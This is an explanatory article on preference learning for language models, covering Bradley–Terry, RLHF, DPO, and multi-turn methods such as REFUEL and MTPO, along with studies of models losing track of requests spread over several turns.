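# Preference learning for multi-turn dialogue and for preferences that no scalar reward can represent

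## How language models are trained on human comparisons

Preference learning trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers apply it after a model has learned to predict text, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. The standard methods make two simplifications. People compare single replies rather than whole conversations, and the mathematics assumes that their choices reflect a hidden numerical score. Since 2023, researchers have published methods for language models that drop one or both of these simplifications.

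### Prompts, replies and comparisons

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The *prompt*, x, is the text the model receives, and the *reply*, y, is the text it produces. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A model is therefore a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions for reward, such a rule is called a *policy* and written π, and π(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x. Training changes the policy by moving probability from some replies to others.

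Developers use human comparisons late in training. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and developers then usually fine-tune it on example replies that people wrote. Preference learning starts from the resulting model. Developers commonly keep a frozen copy of it as the *reference policy*, μ, and measure how far the model moves from that copy during later training.

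A comparison consists of a prompt, two replies and a person's choice between them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A labeller picks the first, and the prompt, the preferred reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻ become one record in the training set.

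In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Their tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A model of such data therefore has to predict the probability of each choice.

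### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to get those probabilities is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each reply has a score r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The sign ≻ means "preferred to", and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two replies have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the formula predicts that the first reply wins roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability, because the zero point is arbitrary. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

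*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the Bradley–Terry formula to the Elo rating system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from the theory of choice. They assume that a person perceives each option's score plus some random noise, and picks the option with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

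The formula can represent only some patterns of preference. If reply A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap in reward is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. People's actual judgements need not add up this way, and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula for a smaller problem, which is that people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. They assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap.

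### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the scores from the comparisons, then uses the scores to train the policy. Christiano and colleagues did this with simulated robots and Atari games, showing people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it at larger scale to summaries of Reddit posts. Most later work follows the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used to build InstructGPT from GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). That method has three steps after the initial fine-tuning.

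To collect comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers and gathered rankings for some 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine replies. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

**Fit a reward model.** A *reward model* is a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. Ouyang and colleagues started from a fine-tuned language model, removed its final layer and trained it to output a score. For each pair the loss, meaning the quantity that training makes small, is

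−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the reward model scores the preferred reply 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred reply 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other's. In a test that split the labellers into five groups, reward models correctly predicted only 72.4% of the choices made by people in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by people in the group left out of training.

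**Maximise reward minus a penalty.** The policy now writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of replies that score well. The algorithm in all three of these language-model projects was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ μ)

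where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own replies. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ μ), is the average of log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x)) over replies drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and τ sets its price. With τ = 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely as it was under μ loses 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, from its score. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward arrives once, at the end of the reply, while the penalty accrues token by token.

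Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps replies close to the ones the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only the style of a passage.

The results made RLHF standard. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3 of the same size. They even preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the large GPT-3. But a high score is reliable only if the labellers' judgements are. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the summaries, perhaps because some used copying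 as a quick check on accuracy.

Language models are now trained with both learned rewards and rewards that a program computes, for instance by running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this stage of training, favors programmed checks wherever a task allows them, because they need few resources, are repeatable, and leave fewer errors for the policy to exploit. Programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, so learned reward models are still used for it, including in much of ordinary conversation.

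### Direct preference optimisation

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a fixed score r, the best policy is

π⋆(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) over all possible replies, the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π⋆.

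So the optimum is the reference policy with each reply reweighted by its score. Suppose only two replies are possible, with the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and μ gives each a probability of one half. As the penalty weakens, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring reply more often: 73% of the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at τ = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. Solving the equation for the score gives

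r(x, y) = τ log(π⋆(y | x)/μ(y | x)) + τ log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, and Z(x) is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains contains no reward model at all, only the policy and its reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the policy under training in the place of π⋆ and minimises, over the recorded comparisons,

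−log σ(τ log[π(y⁺ | x)/μ(y⁺ | x)] − τ log[π(y⁻ | x)/μ(y⁻ | x)])

This loss is the reward-model loss with τ log(π/μ) in place of the score. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected one, then at τ = 0.1 the implied score gap is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the implied probability that the preferred reply wins is only 0.53. Each update pushes the probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model's text degenerate.

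DPO needs no sampling from the model during training and no separate reward network. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled sentiment better than PPO-based RLHF and matched or improved on the quality of its summaries and single-turn dialogue. However, DPO optimises the same objective and inherits the same assumptions, with the score now implicit in the policy. The normalising sums cancel only when both replies answer the same prompt. Two conversations soon diverge, after which their sums differ and no longer cancel.

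### One choice or many

Decision theory has different names for the single reply and the conversation. Choosing a single reply is a *contextual bandit* problem (named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine), in which the learner sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward, with no later consequences. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a contextual bandit. It presents a random customer prompt, takes the reply, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode.

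A *Markov decision process* covers choices with consequences. In the definition that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use, it consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

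"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward over the whole run, so an action's value includes the rewards that follow from it. Its *Q-value* is the expected total reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) maps a dialogue onto this scheme. The state is the transcript through the user's latest message, and the action is the model's next reply. The transition happens when the user writes another message, which is added to the transcript along with the reply to form the new state. Suppose a user writes that an airline has cancelled a flight, and the model asks which airline. One user might name the carrier, another might paste in the whole booking, and a third might give up. The same action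 in the same state can therefore lead to different next states, with probabilities that depend on the users, not the model. After H turns the conversation ends, and the reward model scores the complete transcript. The Markov condition holds automatically because the state contains everything anyone has written. With H = 1, the scheme reduces to the contextual bandit.

Confusingly, a single reply can also count as a Markov decision process, with each token as an action. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the transitions are then deterministic, because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. A dialogue differs because someone else writes part of the text between replies.

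The bandit form narrows the original method. Christiano and colleagues trained agents that acted over many steps, and scored a clip by adding up the predicted rewards of all its steps. Language-model training reduced this to one reply and one score, partly because the learner in a bandit problem does not have to discover how its environment responds.

### Two assumptions that come apart

Standard RLHF and DPO assume a single turn and a scalar score, but either assumption can be dropped without the other. REFUEL, an algorithm by Gao and colleagues, drops only the single-turn assumption. It trains on whole simulated conversations, and a reward model still gives each one a scalar score.

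In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) keep the single-turn setting but replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two replies and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. Its only built-in constraint is that the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1, so it can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Because there may then be no single best reply, their algorithm, Nash-MD, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

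*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) drops both assumptions. Its algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), learns from judgements of which of two complete conversations is better. The same framework also yields a version for scalar rewards, so the length of the interaction and the form of the feedback can be chosen separately.

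| | Scalar score | General pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Single turn** | RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT | Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues |
| **Whole conversation** | REFUEL, from Gao and colleagues | MTPO, from Lang and colleagues |

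## Why comparisons are usually made one turn at a time

Researchers first compared single replies because their tasks called for only one. Ziegler and colleagues gave a model a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and had it write the next 24, or gave it an article to summarise. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, with no later turns that could have changed their judgement. Stiennon and colleagues kept this single-reply arrangement for Reddit summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Each episode consisted of writing one summary, which the reward model scored as a whole.

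Ouyang and colleagues applied the same set-up to a general assistant. Most of their prompts came from customers trying out early InstructGPT models, and only 8.4% of the prompts in the comparison data were chat. Almost half asked the model to generate something, such as a short story. Most of these tasks could fairly be described as one prompt and one reply.

### Treating a dialogue as a long prompt

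In the same period, the AI company Anthropic collected real conversations for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and asked for help with any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful one and continued from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the helpfulness data contained about 118,000 comparisons in total.

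The training nevertheless handled one reply at a time. Each record had a prompt and two replies. The prompt was the whole dialogue so far, which always began and ended with a human turn. The reward model took all of this as input but was trained to score only the final reply. Bai and colleagues call it a preference model, though it returns a single score. The policy then received the same prompts without the recorded replies and generated one reply to each.

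In symbols, a conversation x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_H, y_H turns into

prompt x = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_H), reply y = y_H

The earlier replies y₁ to y_{H−1} are now part of the prompt, so training on this record does nothing to improve them. A four-turn conversation can supply four records, so early turns are also trained, but each is treated as a separate bandit problem whose prompt is the transcript so far. Gao and colleagues say that single-turn methods are commonly applied to dialogue data by keeping only the last turn, and note that the inventors of DPO did this with the Anthropic conversations.

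Bai and colleagues planned to train policies over several turns later, and pointed out that this would require a separate model to write the human's messages.

### What the one-turn form saves

The most obvious advantage of comparing single turns is that labellers read less for each comparison. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four outputs at once to spread the effort of understanding a prompt across them. Ouyang and colleagues showed up to nine, so a labeller could produce 36 comparisons by reading one prompt and nine replies. A labeller who compares two five-turn conversations with the same opening message reads ten replies and nine user messages to produce one comparison.

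Reinforcement learning also needs far more episodes than people could take part in. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 labelled examples but trained the policy on 2 million episodes. With a fixed prompt, an episode needs no human, because the model writes a reply and the reward model scores it. If each episode were a five-turn conversation, someone would have to write four more user messages per episode, or 8 million in total. Prompts can also be generated by a model. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their data and another 369,000 that a language model had written.

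Single prompts are also easier to reuse. A customer's request from last month is still a valid test of today's model. A logged conversation is valid only until the new model's reply differs from the recorded one, because the user's next message was a response to the recorded reply.

Ziegler and colleagues had collected labels continuously while the policy changed, instead of reusing old data. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained on labels gathered beforehand. But a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and the team often discovered bad labelling only after a training run had finished. They recommended collecting labels in batches, which Stiennon and colleagues then did.

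Finally, scoring one reply at a time avoids the problem of dividing credit among turns. When a five-turn conversation gets a single score, the training algorithm has to determine which of the five replies were responsible for it. A smaller version of the problem remains within each reply, where one score covers dozens or hundreds of tokens.

These are good reasons, mostly about cost, but they don't imply that the replies in a conversation are unrelated. Ziegler and colleagues identified dialogue as a special case as early as 2019, because its goal is hard to define without the human participant and its length makes it easier for a model to drift from its training data.

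### Covariate shift

*Covariate shift* is a mismatch between the inputs a model is trained on and those it meets in use. In dialogue the input is the history, and the model writes half of it. Let s stand for the history up to the user's latest message. The two situations are

- in training: s comes from recorded conversations, and y from π(· | s);
- in use: s comes from conversations with π itself, and y from π(· | s).

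A policy can therefore do very well on the recorded histories and badly in its own conversations. Suppose 5% of recorded histories contain an earlier mistake by the model, and the trained model makes a mistake in one reply out of ten. If its mistakes are independent, then by the fifth turn 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of its own histories contain at least one, so it has to recover from mistakes far more often than it did in training.

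Sampling fresh replies from the current policy does not solve this, because the histories are still old. Gao and colleagues therefore separated the two choices in their experiments. They found that fresh histories raised average win rates by two to four percentage points over recorded ones when both versions trained only the last reply.

The way people collect data can widen the gap. Anthropic's crowdworkers also tried to provoke harmful replies, and in those sessions they chose the *more* harmful of two replies and continued from it, so the histories in that half of the data get worse as they go on. Bai and colleagues thought this unlikely to be ideal for teaching good behaviour, and recommended that others let conversations move in the better direction.

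The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point, which can help old histories remain typical only if the reference policy wrote them. It did not when a developer trains on somebody else's dataset. Even when it did, the differences add up over a conversation. Shani and colleagues, who developed MTPO, prove that the KL divergence between two policies over whole conversations is the expected sum of their divergences at each turn. A divergence of 2 per reply, harmless enough in a single exchange, becomes 10 over five turns.

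Collecting new comparisons regularly is a better remedy for outdated conversation histories. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly weekly and gave crowdworkers the new versions. As a result, 22,000 of the helpfulness comparisons have fairly recent histories, but the policy still learned one reply at a time.

### Clarifying questions

Comparing one turn at a time can also make training short-sighted. Shani and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. People usually want a direct answer, but here asking for details might be better. A labeller who sees only the next reply has to choose between an answer and a question without knowing how the user would respond or what the chatbot would do with the response.

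Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Answering one of them immediately succeeds half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. Asking which meaning is right leads to a correct answer 95% of the time, for an expected value of 0.85 after subtracting 0.1 for trying the user's patience. The question has the higher Q-value, even though that reply contains no answer.

Single-turn comparisons would, in principle, point training in the right direction if labellers judged each reply by its Q-value. Shani and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this, because it requires predicting what both the user and the model will say later in the conversation. They support this with an argument rather than evidence from human labellers, although their single-turn baselines did worse than conversation-level training in a simulated classroom.

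Having the user do the labelling, as in the Anthropic data, would not help in the example. The user knows which meaning was intended, so they pick the guess when it is right and the question when the guess is wrong, and each reply wins half the time. Bai and colleagues gave every comparison equal weight, however strong the preference. Under that rule, a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn the same score for both replies, even though the question is only slightly worse when the guess is right and far better when it is wrong.

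Ouyang and colleagues had a different difficulty because their labellers had not written the prompts and had to infer what the writers wanted. The researchers instructed the labellers to skip any input where the task was very unclear. This is sensible if the aim is consistent labels, but it removes many requests for which a clarifying question would have been the best reply.

Negotiation has the same structure. Shani and colleagues mention a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake by itself but may be a good move in a longer strategy.

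### Conversations that took different courses

Comparisons between replies to the same history cannot show which history was better. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two replies' scores, and adding any number c(s) to the scores of all replies that follow a history s leaves that difference unchanged. Since c(s) can differ for every history without affecting the model's fit, the data determine the ranking of replies within a history but not the gap between histories.

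Suppose two conversations start from the same request. In one, the model asks a question and then answers correctly. In the other, it guesses wrongly, apologises and then answers correctly. Labellers can compare alternative second replies within each conversation, but those comparisons don't show which conversation the user would rather have had. Only the first-turn comparison, between the question and the guess, bears on that, and the labeller made it before seeing how either conversation turned out.

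A reward model will still score both transcripts, because it accepts any text. But the difference between the scores depends on how the model happens to generalise, and no labeller has checked it. Shani and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing finished conversations that share only their starting point.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

As of 2025, models did worse when a task was spread over several turns, as one would expect if single-turn training has these weaknesses. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into *shards*, small pieces that together contain the same information. In one of the original maths problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long he will need, then gives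 the rate, the target and the melting in later turns. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

The six tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, elementary maths, captioning tables and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, so on tasks with right and wrong answers a model could make several attempts. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs per instruction and condition, for more than 200,000 conversations.

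Every model did worse on every task than when it got the original instruction in a single message, and performance fell by 39% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.3% to 43.8% on the database task. The wording of the shards explains little of the drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they got all the shards as a list in one message.

Laban and colleagues split the decline into two parts. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs of the same instruction, roughly its best case. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between the best and worst runs of the same instruction. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied greatly from run to run. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes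 most of the randomness, still left a gap of about 30 points for the two models tested.

The transcripts suggest that performance drops because models propose full solutions too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and keep their earlier answers when new facts contradict them. Performance dropped about as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

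A follow-up test on four of the tasks is especially relevant to covariate shift. Laban and colleagues added a last message that restated every shard, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. The model scored 90.9% when the same list was the only message. The final request was complete in both cases, so the 14-point gap came from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own failed attempts.

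The length of a conversation alone does not cause the decline. When the user gave the models a German document to translate two sentences at a time, neither of the two models tested got worse, presumably because they could translate each piece without revising the rest.

### Intent or capability

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept the decline but dispute the diagnosis. They split performance into working out what the user wants, I, from the conversation so far, C, and then carrying it out:

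P(reply | C) = Σ_I P(reply | I) · P(I | C)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. In their view, the model can still carry out a clear request, and the problem is in the second factor. Users leave things out, and the model assumes they mean what an average user would. They also regard early guessing as rational, because training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies.

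The simulated user does not help correct the model, whereas a real person who saw it assume something false might say so. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a later study of systems that retrieve documents, includes its instructions for such a user. They describe someone who is "inherently lazy", gives minimal information and should not be proactive.

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by putting a second language model, the *mediator*, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, using rules that another model has derived from pairs of failed and successful attempts. Liu and colleagues used four of the original tasks and put the shards in a more natural order.

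| Average score on four tasks | Whole request at once | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The mediator recovers more than half of the loss for each model. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns barely helped GPT-4o-mini, raising it to 56.5%, so forgetting is probably not the main problem. Together, these results are decent evidence that the models mainly have trouble interpreting the conversation.

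Liu and colleagues also argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the missing information is not in the conversation. That may be true of many real users, but not of this benchmark, where the user has normally revealed everything by the last turn and models do well with the same shards in one message. The mediator, too, can succeed only if the conversation contains the information. Their claim that models of all sizes degrade by a constant 60% or so seems to be a mistake, since the models in the earlier study *kept* about 60% of their performance.

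Training has closed much of the gap for small models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 71.7% on sharded instructions, about what it had scored with all the shards in one message. The training examples included middle-turn replies that put off answering. The model scored nearly as high (70.1%) when it wrote those replies itself. The simulated user never changed goals or took anything back, so the result may not carry over to messier conversations.

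GPT-5.2, the newest model Liu and colleagues tested, did no better than the much older GPT-4o-mini when requests came in pieces. GPT-5.2 is no longer current in late 2026, and the decline could be smaller in its successors.

Laban and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested finished models that differ in size, data and training all at once, so neither study shows that single-turn preference training causes the problem. Early guessing could equally come from one-turn comparisons, from the example replies used in fine-tuning, or from pretraining text in which questions tend to be complete. The success of fine-tuning doesn't identify the cause either, because it could work whichever of these is responsible. Gao and colleagues trained the same starting model both on last replies and on whole conversations, but they measured win rates in simulated dialogues, not success on requests that arrive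 in pieces.

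## Optimising a scalar reward over a whole conversation

Developers can train on whole conversations using a single numerical score, but they then have to divide it among all H replies, some of which may have helped while others did harm.

### Dividing one score among several replies

The Q-value gives an exact definition of the credit each reply deserves. Let s_h be the history up to the user's h-th message, y_h the model's reply to it, and V(s_h) the average Q-value of the replies the policy might give at that point. The credit, usually called the *advantage*, is

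A(s_h, y_h) = Q(s_h, y_h) − V(s_h)

It is positive when the reply leads to better results than the policy's usual reply to the same history. The final reward r then splits exactly:

r − V(s₁) = Σ_h A(s_h, y_h) + Σ_{h<H} [V(s_{h+1}) − Q(s_h, y_h)]

The first sum is the total credit for the H replies. The second is luck, since it measures how much more or less favourable each user message was than expected.

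In the earlier example of an ambiguous request, guessing had a Q-value of 0.5 and asking a question had 0.85. A policy that does each half the time starts from V = 0.675. If it asks, the user explains, and the model then answers wrongly, the total reward is −0.1 (0 for the answer, minus 0.1 for the user's patience), which is 0.775 below the expected value. The question has an advantage of +0.175 and the wrong answer −0.95. Training that penalises both replies equally for the failure makes the good question less likely.

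Giving every reply the same credit still works on average. Over enough conversations, good questions appear more often in successes than in failures, so training makes them more likely. But each reply's credit also includes random variation from the other replies and the user, so longer conversations need more data. A common remedy is a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the value of each history or reply. Critics for language models can have billions of parameters, and Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL without one to avoid the extra memory use and instability.

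### How REFUEL works

REFUEL estimates differences in Q-value from pairs of conversations that share a beginning. In each iteration, it collects data with the current policy, π_t:

1. Choose an opening prompt and a random turn h.
2. Let π_t converse with the user up to the user's h-th message, which gives the history s_h.
3. Sample two replies to that history, y_h and y_h′.
4. Continue both conversations to turn H with π_t, and score the two complete transcripts as r and r′.

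The histories come from the current policy, which avoids covariate shift. The second conversation requires a *reset* to turn h. The model only has to reread the earlier transcript, but a person can't forget what they have just read, so in practice the method needs a simulated user. It also takes more computation. With five turns, one pair takes eight model replies and six simulated user messages on average, compared with two replies and no user messages for a single-turn pair.

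The new policy is the one that minimises the average of

( (1/η) [log(π(y_h | s_h)/π_t(y_h | s_h)) − log(π(y_h′ | s_h)/π_t(y_h′ | s_h))] − (r − r′) )²

where η is the step size. This is an ordinary regression. It fits the change in the two replies' log-probabilities to the difference between the final rewards.

The formula comes from the same steps that led to DPO. In each iteration, Gao and colleagues want a policy with a high average Q-value that stays close to the last one:

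maximise E[Q(s_h, y_h)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t)

Here 1/η plays the part of τ, and π_t replaces the fixed reference policy. The solution has the familiar form

π_{t+1}(y | s) = π_t(y | s) exp(ηQ(s, y)) / Z(s)

As in DPO, Z(s) is the same for both replies to a history, so solving for the two Q-values and subtracting one from the other removes it:

Q(s_h, y_h) − Q(s_h, y_h′) = (1/η) [log(π_{t+1}(y_h | s_h)/π_t(y_h | s_h)) − log(π_{t+1}(y_h′ | s_h)/π_t(y_h′ | s_h))]

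The two conversations diverge after turn h, but this is not a problem because the later replies affect the loss only through the rewards.

The Q-values on the left are unknown, but r − r′ is an unbiased estimate of their difference. This is because r is the result of one conversation in which the policy gave y_h and then carried on as usual, and the Q-value is by definition the average of such results. The average of the targets minimises the squared error, so with enough data the regression recovers the true difference even though each target is noisy.

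Suppose the two conversations score 1.2 and 0.7, the step size is 1, and the two replies start out equally likely. The target is 0.5. A perfect fit raises the odds of the first reply over the second from 1 to exp(0.5), or about 1.65, which gives the first reply about 62% of their combined probability. With a step size of 2, it would get about 73%.

The regression also uses the size of the difference, which can matter more than which conversation won. In the ambiguous request, a lucky guess ends at 1 and a successful question at 0.9, because asking used up some patience. The question therefore wins only 47.5% of pairs, and a method that recorded only the winner would learn to guess. The average difference is still 0.35 in favour of the question, so REFUEL would learn to ask. This advantage depends on how accurately the reward model's score differences reflect how much better one conversation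 is than the other.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy that its training data cover. Let J(π) be a policy's expected final reward and π⋆ the policy to match. After T iterations, at least one of the policies produced so far satisfies

J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ O( H√(1/T) + H√(C_s C_y ε) )

The first term shrinks as the iterations go on. In the second, ε is a bound on the regression's average squared error in predicting Q-value differences, measured on the current policy's own conversations. The other two quantities express coverage:

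- C_y is the largest value of π⋆(y | s)/π_t(y | s), over all replies, histories and iterations;
- C_s is the largest ratio between the probabilities with which π⋆ and π_t reach the same history.

Both have to be finite, and the bound is useful only if they are moderate. In a dialogue they are closely linked, because the probability of a history is the product of its reply probabilities and user-message probabilities, and the user-message probabilities are the same for both policies. If π⋆ is at most twice as likely as π_t to give any reply, C_y is at most 2, but C_s can double with each turn and reach 2⁴, or 16, by the fifth. The regression's typical error is then multiplied by √32, or about 5.7, on top of the factor H.

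The theorem does not guarantee the best possible policy. Gao and colleagues say such a guarantee shouldn't be expected, because methods of this kind don't explore strategically. If the starting model almost never asks clarifying questions, REFUEL will rarely sample them and has little chance to learn their value.

Older analyses of natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm, assume that the learner can approximate Q-values. REFUEL has the easier task of fitting only the differences in Q-values between replies to the same history, so it doesn't have to learn how well the conversation is going overall. However, the theorem assumes a uniformly random starting policy and many iterations. The main experiment started from a trained chat model and ran for two iterations, so we can infer little about its results from the bound.

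### What training on every turn gained

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model from Meta, on opening prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of complex reasoning tasks and general chat. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-it simulated the user for up to five turns, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored the transcripts. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 dialogues.

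| Win rate (%) against the original model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, second iteration | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Best baseline: last reply only, fresh histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-it, without this training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

A win rate near 50% on 500 dialogues has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 points. REFUEL's average lead over the best baseline is 2.4 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that REFUEL is better. The evidence is also weak for the claim that the 8B model outperforms the 70B model on long dialogues. The 8B model leads only at turns 4 and 5, by 4.2 and 3.2 points, and is well behind on average.

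The baselines together make a better case. REFUEL takes its loss from REBEL, an earlier single-turn algorithm by some of the same researchers, and they also ran REBEL with older histories and with training on the last reply only:

| Average win rate (%) | Recorded histories | Fresh histories |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last reply trained | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| A random turn trained | 54.2 | 56.6 |

Fresh histories and training on every turn each add about 2.5 points, and their benefits add up. Each change on its own also improved the DPO and RLOO versions (RLOO is another reinforcement-learning algorithm) by 1 to 6 points, and this consistency is more convincing than any single gap.

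In a second experiment, the users' messages came from recorded dialogues and stayed the same whatever the model replied. REFUEL beat the original model in 82.8% of comparisons on the Anthropic conversations, against 80.2% for the best baseline. On UltraInteract the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Training on every turn with recorded histories made the model worse on UltraInteract, where it won only 34.4% of comparisons with the original model.

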